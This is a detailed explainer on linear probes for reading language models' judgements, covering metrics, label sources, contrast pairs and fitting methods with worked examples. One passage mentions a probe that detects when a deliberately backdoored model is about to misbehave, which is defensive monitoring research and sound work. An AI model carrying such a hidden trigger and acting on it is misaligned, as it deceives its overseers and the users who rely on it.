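# Linear probes for reading a language model's judgements and matching them to human labels

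## What a linear probe is and what it can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The model stays unchanged. In the simplest case, researchers take a thousand statements labelled "true" or "false", run each one through the model, save the internal numbers, and look for a weighted sum of them that is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the same sum also separates true from false statements that were not used in the fitting, the model's internal numbers contain information correlated with the label.

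The method extends to other judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether an act is good. Much of the interest in it comes from a problem with LLM judges, the language models that developers use to grade text. A judge's stated answer, or verdict, can depend on which candidate came first or which was longer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ask whether the model in such cases lacks the information needed for the right verdict or has it but doesn't express it in the output. Probes offer a way to find out, but their results are easy to over-interpret, because a probe that agrees with people 85% of the time is compatible with several quite different accounts of the model.

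### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Each has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence gives a researcher about 1.3 million numbers to look through.

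Each layer adds to a token's list instead of replacing it. In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and with a normalisation step left out, layer ℓ computes

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each token's list separately. The running total h is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021). At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting list plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's stream into a score for every possible next token, and these scores determine a verdict such as "TRUE" or "A".

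Attention carries information forward, so one token's activation can reflect the whole passage before it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the activation at the punctuation mark ending a sentence held information about whether the sentence was true.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept may correspond to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular mixture of all its numbers. There is no reason to expect a single number to represent anything by itself, since no operation on the stream singles out individual coordinates. Barez and colleagues state the hypothesis in two parts: projecting an activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. In the strong version all concepts work this way, and in the weak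 version some do. They count the success of linear probes across many models as support for the weak version, and list enough nonlinear counterexamples to make the strong one hard to defend. For a probe to work, only the first part has to be true, and only for the concept the probe targets.

Two papers offer explanations for why a deep, nonlinear network would store information in a form that a linear probe can read. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes earlier successes in linear interpretability as largely descriptive and offers a theory that traces them to constraints in the architecture. Alain and Bengio (2016) give an older, partial explanation in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Because the last step of a classifier network is itself linear, training pushes the final layer to represent the classes in a linearly separable way, and any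 separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

### The formula

Given an activation x, a linear probe computes a score

s = w·x + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. To compute w·x, we multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. We then add the constant b to get the score. For example, say x has three numbers instead of 4,096. If x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.

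The researcher can turn the score s into a class by setting a threshold. With the usual threshold of zero, a positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 1 becomes 0.73. The researcher must check separately whether 73% of the statements with that score are true. For more than two classes, the probe has one weight list per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a rating on a scale, the researcher can fit s directly as a regression. For a choice between two answers, as in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) feed the probe the difference between the activations from two prompts that differ only in the final answer.

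Geometrically, w is the probe direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise prediction error on labelled examples. For the usual logistic loss this problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A linear probe can overfit, though. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples, it can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its performance on the training examples is therefore almost meaningless, and only results on held-out examples are worth reporting.

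### Measures of agreement

Four measures are common in this literature. In work on preferences, they compare the probe's output with human labels, so a high score means that the probe agrees with people, who may disagree with each other or be wrong.

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the probe's class matches the label. A probe that picks the panel's preferred answer in 82 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 0.82.
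- F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged items deserved it) with recall (how many of the deserving items the probe flagged), as 2PR/(P + R). If 10 answers in a set are bad and a probe flags 8, of which 6 are bad, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.
- AUROC is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairings come out in the right order, and AUROC is 0.75.
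- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and suits graded scores. Pearson's version measures how close the relation is to a straight line, Spearman's only whether the ranks match: probe scores of 1, 2 and 100 against human ratings of 1, 2 and 3 give a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a probe that calls everything good scores 0.90 without finding any of the bad ones, which is a reason to use F1 on the rare class. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, and no single threshold is comparable across kinds of probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data. For example, if a new dataset shifts every score up by five points, every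 example may land on the "true" side of the threshold. Accuracy on a balanced test would then be 50%, but AUROC would not change. The probe's direction still works, and only the threshold is wrong.

### Why a weak classifier

A weak classifier is preferable for probing, even though stronger ones often score higher, because a strong one could work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough examples. In the extreme case, the researcher has used the human labels to train a new judge on the language model's activations, and the new judge's agreement with people is little evidence of how the language model judges.

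Hewitt and Liang measured how much this matters. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model that produces a vector for each word in context. They also built a control task in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have encoded these random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second was much better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

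The linear probe also learned random tags, with 71.2% accuracy. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the random-tag test suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. This limits its use for judgements of truth or quality, which concern whole sentences or longer texts.

A linear probe roughly measures how much the model has already done to make information easy to use, rather than how much information a representation holds. Pimentel and colleagues correctly argue, as Belinkov reports, that the best estimate of the amount of information comes from the most complex probe available. A linear probe will also miss a property that the activations encode nonlinearly, so its failure does not show that the information is absent. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between holding information and making it easy to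 use with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. Both can carry the same information about whether a lion is there, but only the photograph lets a person act in time. Similarly, a model's later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can make it easier to use.

Even a linear probe can pick up a confound. If length predicts the human label and the model encodes length along some direction, the probe will learn to detect length.

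### From image layers to judgements

Probing predates both large language models and the study of truth in them. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio had the same idea for image networks and named the classifiers "probes", comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes' error at naming the object fell with almost every successive block of layers, from 0.94 after the first to 0.31 after the last. In the years that followed, language researchers mostly used probes to study grammar and word meaning.

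*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned probing research towards truth. Its method uses no human labels, because the researchers worried that labels would fail where people cannot tell what is true. It takes yes-no questions, attaches each answer in turn, and searches for a direction along which the two resulting probabilities add up to one and the smaller is close to zero. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. When the researchers filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the accuracy of its output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady. That result did a lot to popularise the idea that a model's internals might be more reliable than what it writes.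 However, the search does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so for the evaluation the researchers took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell used labels and a harder test, training a classifier on five topics and testing it on a sixth. Across 6,084 true and false sentences, average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so the worry about strong classifiers fully applies to it, although later papers often list it among linear probes and Marks and Tegmark describe it as logistic regression.

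Before Marks and Tegmark's work, critics had shown that such probes could fail on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by simplifying the data. They wrote short, unambiguous statements about cities, translations and number sizes, and looked for a single direction separating true from false in the LLaMA-2 models. One rival explanation was that the probes tracked how probable the text was. Truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about which country a city is in, but at −0.63 for the negated versions, so the negated versions make it possible to tell truth and probability apart. They concluded that a more general truth direction emerges as models grow, and that the simplest estimate of it, the average activation of true statements minus the average of false ones, performed as well as more complex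 fits.

When a probe is trained to detect whether statements are true, someone can look up the right answers. Maiya and colleagues applied linear probes to preferences instead, and obtained F1 scores of roughly 0.8 against the majority vote of human raters on MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers.

### Three claims to keep apart

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that discussions of probing tend to run together.

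The first is decodability, meaning that someone can predict the judgement from the activations. A probe tests this directly by how well it predicts held-out items compared with suitable controls. But the probe decodes the label it was fitted to. If people supplied the labels, we need further evidence to conclude that a direction that predicts what people say is also the model's own judgement.

The second is causal influence, meaning that changing those activations changes the verdict. No probe score can show this, so researchers test it by intervening while the model runs. They add a direction to the activations (steering), remove one (ablation), or copy in activations from a different run (patching). Marks and Tegmark gave a model two solved examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced single activations with those from a run where the city was Toronto,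 and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at a few positions moved it substantially. This kind of experiment replaces the entire activation, so showing that the probe direction in particular affects the output requires changing only the component along w.

The third is causal use, meaning that the model used that information to reach its verdict. This is the hardest to establish. Steering can push an activation to values that never occur in an ordinary run, so a verdict that flips under steering shows what the model can respond to, which may differ from what it responded to in the original run. Ablation comes closer to establishing causal use. Amnesic probing subtracts the component along the probe direction, replacing x with x − (w·x/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the model's behaviour degrades. But Barez and colleagues warn that the output may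 stay the same because the model holds the same information elsewhere, or change because the ablation damaged neighbouring concepts. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim the first two for their judges and leave causal use open.

A probe can decode information that doesn't affect the model's output, because activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most aligned with a truth probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers, and Bajwa and Poesio find that the direction that best detects a behaviour is not always the best one for producing it. Among the 39 judges for which Mukherjee and Sitaram had both measurements, the depth at which an intervention first flipped the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict.

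The evidence a project needs depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detects when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. For an alarm like that, decodability is enough, as long as the probe keeps working on the cases it will be used on. A claim that a judge recognised the better answer and then chose the worse one also needs evidence from interventions, because it is a claim about how the model reached its verdict.

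## Choosing the judgement and the labels

The meaning of a probe's score depends largely on its labels, which usually come from one of three sources. A probe trained on human ratings learns to match people's opinions. One trained on checkable facts learns to detect correctness. One trained on a model's own choices learns to predict what that model prefers, meaning only what it reliably picks.

On easy items, labels based on correctness, human preference and the model's own choice agree, because people like the correct answer and the model picks it. On harder items they differ. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 judged two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The first assistant answered 19, which is correct, and the second answered 20. GPT-4 gave the correct answer when asked the question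 separately, but as a judge it repeated the second assistant's counting mistake and chose 20. Suppose there had been two answers of 19, one with clear working and one without, alongside the answer of 20. Correctness labels would treat the two answers of 19 as equal, most people would presumably prefer the one with the working, and GPT-4 might still choose 20. Probes trained on these sets of labels would therefore learn different things.

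Checkable labels are the cleanest, but they cover a narrow range of judgements. They also don't show whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's beliefs about them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on true and false commonsense claims, and kept only those that both of its models answered correctly all three times. This filter removes facts the models don't know. It also removes every item on which the truth and the model's belief differ, and a researcher would need those items to tell which of the two the probe tracks.

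Labels taken from a model's choices depend on the prompt. Gilg and colleagues recorded which tasks Gemma-3-27B chose to do, first with no special instructions and then with prompts that gave it a character. With the "slacker" prompt, one of the model's three favourite tasks was a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. With the "evil" prompt, its preferences correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its default ones. Choice labels therefore suit questions about what a model will do under a given prompt, but they are a poor basis for a judge meant to stand in for people.

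Some researchers save money by having other language models supply the labels. This can work for clear-cut categories. When Gilg and colleagues used three models to sort prompts into harmful and benign, a check by hand agreed with the labels on 29 of 30 prompts. Using model labels is riskier for matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.356, almost the same as the human raters' scores did (0.357), but correlated with the human scores at only 0.207. A probe trained on the judges' consensus would learn the standard their scores share.

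### Human comparisons and ratings

MT-Bench, the source of the chatbot comparisons in this literature, contains 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. For some maths and reasoning questions, the labellers could consult a reference solution, so those votes are partly labels of correctness. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the interface showed them its judgement and let them change their vote, which they were willing to do in 34% of cases. Anyone training on votes gathered this way should check whether the votes were recorded before that step.

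In other datasets, human labellers rated texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and surprise. NEWSROOM and SummEval pair news articles with summaries, and HANNA pairs prompts with short stories. Maiya and colleagues turn these ratings into pairwise comparisons. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that language models match expert labellers better when comparing texts than when scoring them. A choice between two texts also suits a probe with two classes.

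A researcher can convert ratings into preference labels by comparing two summaries of the same article on the same quality and labelling the higher-rated one as preferred. If the ratings are equal, the researcher can drop the pair or call it a tie. For example, five summaries with coherence ratings of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 make nine usable pairs and one tie. The researcher should randomise which summary comes first so that position doesn't predict the label.

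Comparisons remove differences in strictness between raters. If one person scores two summaries 4 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 2, they disagree on both scores but agree on which summary is better. However, converting scores to comparisons discards the size of the gap. A pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2, although the second label is much more likely to flip if someone rates the pair again. Dropping pairs with small gaps reduces this noise but makes the test easier. The pairs are also not independent, since all nine in the example come from five ratings, so pairs from one article belong together in either the training data or the test data.

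For moral judgements, *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) uses 464 short scenarios with human ratings, which Dillion and colleagues gathered from five published papers. The scenarios have no answer key, and another population might rate some of them differently.

### Label noise and human agreement

Maiya and colleagues cite 80% agreement between human judges on MT-Bench, while Mukherjee and Sitaram give 0.646. Most of the difference probably comes from how ties are handled. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two different raters, picked at random, vote the same way on a random question. Without ties, agreement was 81% for the first turn of the conversations and 82% for the second, which is the source of the rounded 80%. Guessing would give 50%. With "tie" as a third option, agreement was 63% and 67%, and guessing would give 33%. The two turns together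 give about 65%, so 0.646 almost certainly counts ties.

This matters because Mukherjee and Sitaram compare their probe's accuracy of 0.756 with 0.646, the rate of agreement between raters on the same benchmark when ties are included. The probe only chooses between two answers, so the fairer comparison is with the agreement rate that excludes ties, and the probe's accuracy is lower than that. They do warn that agreement between raters measures noise in the labels and is not a ceiling on accuracy.

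The warning is right, and an example from Zheng and colleagues helps explain why. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement rate among them is 1/3. A judge that picks A matches the majority and agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement rate with them is 2/3, higher than the humans' rate with each other, even though it only shares an opinion that two of them already hold.

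Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 when p is 0.9. A probe that always picks the more popular answer then agrees with a single rater 90% of the time, and with the majority of three raters with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 97%. The probe agrees with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other because it has none of their individual lapses, but it is still wrong whenever the more popular answer is wrong.

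On MT-Bench, individual raters matched the majority vote 90% to 91% of the time when ties were excluded. This is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Maiya and colleagues use majority votes as labels, so their F1 of roughly 0.8 is better compared with that 90% than with the 80% they cite.

Averaging ratings has the same effect as taking a majority vote. Mukherjee and colleagues compared LLM judges with human raters on whether answers met the task's requirements. The judges' correlation with single raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. Their correlation with the mean of three raters was 0.519, which makes the same judges appear better than people. To correct for this, the researchers held out one rater and scored both that person and the judge against the mean of the other two. The people then scored higher than the judges.

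Noise in the test labels also lowers a good probe's measured accuracy. If a probe is right 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Random errors in the training labels are less of a problem, because they tend to average out over enough examples. Errors that most raters share don't average out. For example, if most raters favour longer answers regardless of quality, the probe will only learn that preference more reliably from more votes.

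### Turning a model's choices into numbers

To get labels from a model's choices, Gilg and colleagues gave it two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose which to complete. Their pool of 6,000 tasks ranged from ordinary chat requests and maths problems to harmful requests. That makes about 18 million possible pairs, so it helps to be able to score every task from a sample of them. They did this by fitting a Thurstonian model, which gives each task a single number, its utility, on a common scale.

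In the usual form of this model, a task's appeal varies randomly from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the task with more appeal on the day wins. The probability of choosing task i over task j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μᵢ is the utility of task i. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If the model chose i over j on kᵢⱼ occasions, the fit maximises the sum of kᵢⱼ log P(i over j) over all ordered pairs.

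Suppose we offer a model pairs of tasks drawn from writing a story, fixing a bug and writing a phishing email. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume equal noise and choose units so that the denominator is 1. We offer each pair 100 times, and the model picks the story over the bug fix 69 times, the bug fix over the phishing email 84 times, and the story over the phishing email 93 times. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.69, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(1.5) = 0.93, utilities of 1.5 for the story, 1 for the bug fix and 0 for the phishing email fit these choices almost perfectly.

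Utilities rarely fit real choices exactly. If the model had picked the story over the phishing email only 84 times, no three utilities would reproduce all the counts. Maximum likelihood would give utilities of 1.18, 0.82 and 0, which predict about 64, 79 and 88 choices instead of 69, 84 and 84.

Only differences between utilities are meaningful. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a utility of zero does not mean indifference. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because it depends on how we scale the noise. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardise the utilities before comparing how much different characters like each topic. It also matters that the tasks in each pair appear in random order. If a model always picked the first task, each task would then win about half the time, and the fitted utilities would correctly be almost equal.

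The utilities could also depend on which tasks were in the pool. To check this, Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities without each of the five source datasets in turn. For the remaining tasks, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.93 to 0.99. They then used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and 1,000 to test the probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for unseen tasks correlated with their utilities at about 0.87.

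### Making two kinds of value vary independently

Different kinds of value often go together in ordinary text. If the good acts in a dataset always appear in well-formed sentences and the bad acts in sloppy ones, the labels for morality and grammar are identical, and no amount of such data will show which one a probe has learned. The solution is to cross the two properties so that all four combinations occur equally often.

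Cho and colleagues started with 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. This gave 68 sentences. Separate groups of people rated them for morality and for grammar, from −10 to +10, with an average over 41 raters for each sentence. Four of the sentences show the pattern:

| Sentence | Errors | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
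| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 0 | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | 4 | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 0 | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | 3 | −7.45 | −9.20 |

The ratings are a necessary check, because rewriting a sentence can change more than the writer intended. The last example sentence also replaces "counterfeit" with "fake". Across the whole set, people's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), whereas several language models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about wrong acts. People also agreed with each other more about morality (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82) than about grammar (0.66). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

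A second set of 68 sentences pairs each of the same 17 actions with a background object at four price levels. The labels come from retail prices instead of raters. In the kidney example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which may be a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko or a $7,500 Omega. The watch has no bearing on whether donating the kidney was good, so a morality score that rises with the watch's price is picking up something other than morality.

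Cho and colleagues kept both sets for testing and estimated the moral direction from separate sentences, 48 about good acts and 48 about bad ones, by taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. The crossed sets are small, since 68 sentences built on 17 actions contain only 17 independent moral cases. Crossing also separates only the properties the researcher thought to cross. Expensive watches differ from cheap ones in prestige and brand recognition as well as price, and descriptions of wrong acts tend to be unpleasant to read. Cho and colleagues had to run further analyses to rule out emotional tone, rare wording and familiar brand names as explanations for the link between morality and price in the models' ratings.

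## Preparing prompts, recording activations and fitting the probe

A researcher with labelled pairs of answers must turn each pair into a list of numbers that a probe can score. A good way is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in their last word and subtract one activation from the other. The researcher must then choose a fitting method, a token and a layer, and hold out some labelled items to check those choices.

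### Writing a contrast pair

Suppose raters have compared two summaries of a news article for coherence. The prompt below follows the pattern that Maiya and colleagues use. It contains both summaries, then the question of which is more coherent, then the start of the model's reply, including a verdict.

> Here are two summaries of an article about a bridge.
> Choice 1: The council voted on Monday to repair the bridge, which closed in May after an inspection.
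> Choice 2: The bridge closed. Inspection in May. On Monday the council, repair, voted.
> Which summary is more coherent? Reply with one choice.
> The more coherent summary is Choice **1**

The other half of the contrast pair is the same text ending in "2". The researcher runs the model on both prompts without needing it to write anything, saves the activation at the last word of each, and subtracts the activation for "2" from the one for "1".

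The researcher has to read the activations after the differing word. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so before the differing word the two runs have identical activations and the difference is zero. The second run also takes less compute, because the software can reuse the first run's computation for those tokens.

Some researchers instead run the model on each answer separately. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) subtract the final-token activation for the rejected answer from the one for the preferred answer. This is simpler, but every difference between the answers, including length and topic, remains in the result. A contrast pair includes both answers in both prompts, so a fact such as "Choice 1 is longer" cancels in the subtraction unless the model combines it with the verdict.

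### What subtraction and centring remove

Maiya and colleagues treat each activation as a sum of features. In slightly simplified notation, the two activations are

x⁺ = S + V⁺ + J⁺ + noise
x⁻ = S + V⁻ + J⁻ + noise.

S is everything the prompts share, such as the summaries and the question. V is the effect of the verdict word itself, "1" or "2". J is whatever the model represents about whether the stated verdict fits its judgement. Subtracting gives

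x⁺ − x⁻ = (V⁺ − V⁻) + (J⁺ − J⁻) + noise.

Taking the difference removes the shared features but leaves the word difference V⁺ − V⁻ and the judgement difference J⁺ − J⁻. The word difference is the same for every item, so subtracting the average difference over the whole dataset, a step called centring, removes it. The judgement difference remains because it points one way when Choice 1 is better and the opposite way when Choice 2 is better.

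Here is an example with four items and activations of only two numbers. A label of 1 means that people preferred Choice 1.

| Item | Raw difference | Centred difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) | 0 |

The raw differences average (4, 3), and subtracting this average from each difference gives the centred column. The first number is positive for all four items before centring, and its sign matches the label afterwards.

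Centring works best when each choice is better in about half the items, which randomising the order of the answers achieves. If Choice 1 were better in 90% of the items, the average difference would contain the word difference plus 80% of the judgement difference. Centring would leave 0.2 times the judgement difference on the items where Choice 1 is better and −1.8 times on the others, so a little noise could push many of the first group across the threshold. If Choice 1 were always better, centring would remove the judgement completely.

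If a researcher subtracts the rejected answer from the preferred one, every difference has the same label, which is the extreme case of class imbalance. Sinha and colleagues solve this by including each difference twice, once unchanged with label 1 and once with its sign reversed and label 0.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest supervised method is the difference of means. In the example, the items with label 1 average (1.5, 0) and those with label 0 average (−1.5, 0), so the probe direction is their difference, (3, 0). A new item with a raw difference of (4.5, 5) has a centred difference of (0.5, 2). Its score is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.5, so the probe predicts that people will prefer Choice 1. This method is optimal when the noise is equally large in every direction, which is rarely true of activations.

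Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for unequal noise. Its direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance within each class, a table of how the numbers vary together. LDA assumes that both classes have the same covariance. Its probabilities also assume that each class has a normal distribution. In the example, the two items in each class differ by (1, 2), so LDA treats variation along (1, 2) as noise and uses the direction (2, −1), which is unaffected by that variation. The new item scores 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the prediction changes to Choice 2.

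Σ has no inverse here, so we get (2, −1) by adding a tiny constant to its diagonal. The same problem occurs in real models. With 4,096 numbers per activation, Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries, and a few hundred examples are too few to estimate them. The standard remedy is to add a larger constant. As the constant grows, the LDA direction approaches that of the difference of means.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed. It assumes only that the log-odds of the label are linear in them. When a direction separates the training items perfectly, as is nearly always the case with more weights than items, the fit has no finite solution, because larger weights always make the probabilities more extreme and the loss smaller. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights and minimise

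Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 or −1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, b comes out as zero. With λ = 1, the weights are (1.01, −0.19), and the new item scores 0.13. With λ = 0.1, they are (2.15, −0.65), and it scores −0.22. The penalty alone decides which answer the probe prefers.

For graded labels, ridge regression fits the score by least squares with the same kind of penalty. It assumes that the expected rating is linear in the activation and that the noise is similar for all items. Gilg and colleagues use it to predict utilities. Suppose that, instead of yes-or-no labels, we had ratings that put Choice 1 3 points higher in item 1, 1 point higher in item 2, 1 point lower in item 3 and 3 points lower in item 4. Weights of (1.33, 0.33) reproduce all four gaps exactly, and the predicted gap for the new item is 1.33 points in favour of Choice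 1.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the centred differences vary most. Using this direction as the probe assumes that the judgement is the largest source of variation. In the example, the direction is about (0.96, 0.29) and accounts for 76% of the variance. The four items score 2.20, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.20, which separates the classes. However, (−0.96, −0.29) is an equally valid answer, so the new item could score either 1.06 or −1.06, and outside information is needed to determine which sign means "Choice 1 is better".

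| Method | Labels | Direction | Score of (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | (3, 0) | 1.5 |
| LDA, almost no constant added | Yes | (2, −1) | −1 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 1 | Yes | (1.01, −0.19) | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 0.1 | Yes | (2.15, −0.65) | −0.22 |
| Ridge regression, no penalty | Graded | (1.33, 0.33) | 1.33 |
| PCA | No | ±(0.96, 0.29) | ±1.06 |

The scores are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable. Every method in the table separates the four training items perfectly, yet they disagree about the new one. Its second number, 2, is larger than any in the training data, so the small weight each method gives it matters a lot. Accuracy on the training items can't show which weight is right.

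No method is consistently best in practice either. Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means as good as more complex fits for simple true and false statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared it with LDA and logistic regression on several kinds of truth. They chose logistic regression because it did best when they trained it on one kind and tested it on another. Logistic regression is a sensible default, provided the researcher tunes the penalty.

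Another option is to shrink the input first. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduce each activation to its 48 main components and fit a penalised logistic regression with 49 parameters. They also build a smaller probe with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations at each layer to see which verdict they would produce. For a 40-layer model, this gives 40 numbers and a probe with 41 parameters. The 48-component version was more accurate on seven of their eight benchmarks, so the lens loses some of the information in the activations.

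### Choosing the token

With a contrast pair, the natural place to read the activation is the verdict word, because it comes after the question and both answers and can reflect all of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram read one step earlier, where the model is about to give its verdict. The two positions could carry different information, since at the verdict word the model is processing a verdict that somebody else has written. Maiya and colleagues suggest that their probes may detect whether the model agrees with that verdict, which could differ from how it would reach a verdict itself.

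For a single text, the activation can come from the last token, an average over tokens, or a special token that marks the end of a turn. Gilg and colleagues use the end-of-turn token, which they chose by comparing positions on held-out data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found little difference between the last token, the average over the answer and the token with the largest activation, but averaging over the prompt as well made preferred and rejected answers indistinguishable. Their probe scores each answer separately, so the prompt's contribution isn't subtracted out. If the prompt has 900 tokens and the answer has 100, nine tenths of the average comes from the prompt.

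A single average can also bury a short passage that matters, such as one false sentence in a long answer. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe that learns which tokens to count. With one row of A for each token's activation, its score is

softmax(Aq)ᵀ(Av).

The list q sets how much weight each token gets, and v sets how the probe scores that token. This attention probe is no longer linear in the activations, so it has less of the protection that a weak classifier offers.

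### Choosing the layer

Maiya and colleagues trained probes at every layer of models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Their supervised probes improved smoothly with depth and performed best 40% to 50% of the way through the model. The unsupervised probes stayed at an F1 of roughly 0.5 for the early layers, then jumped to up to about 0.8 within the first half of the model. Within each family, the jump came earlier in larger models.

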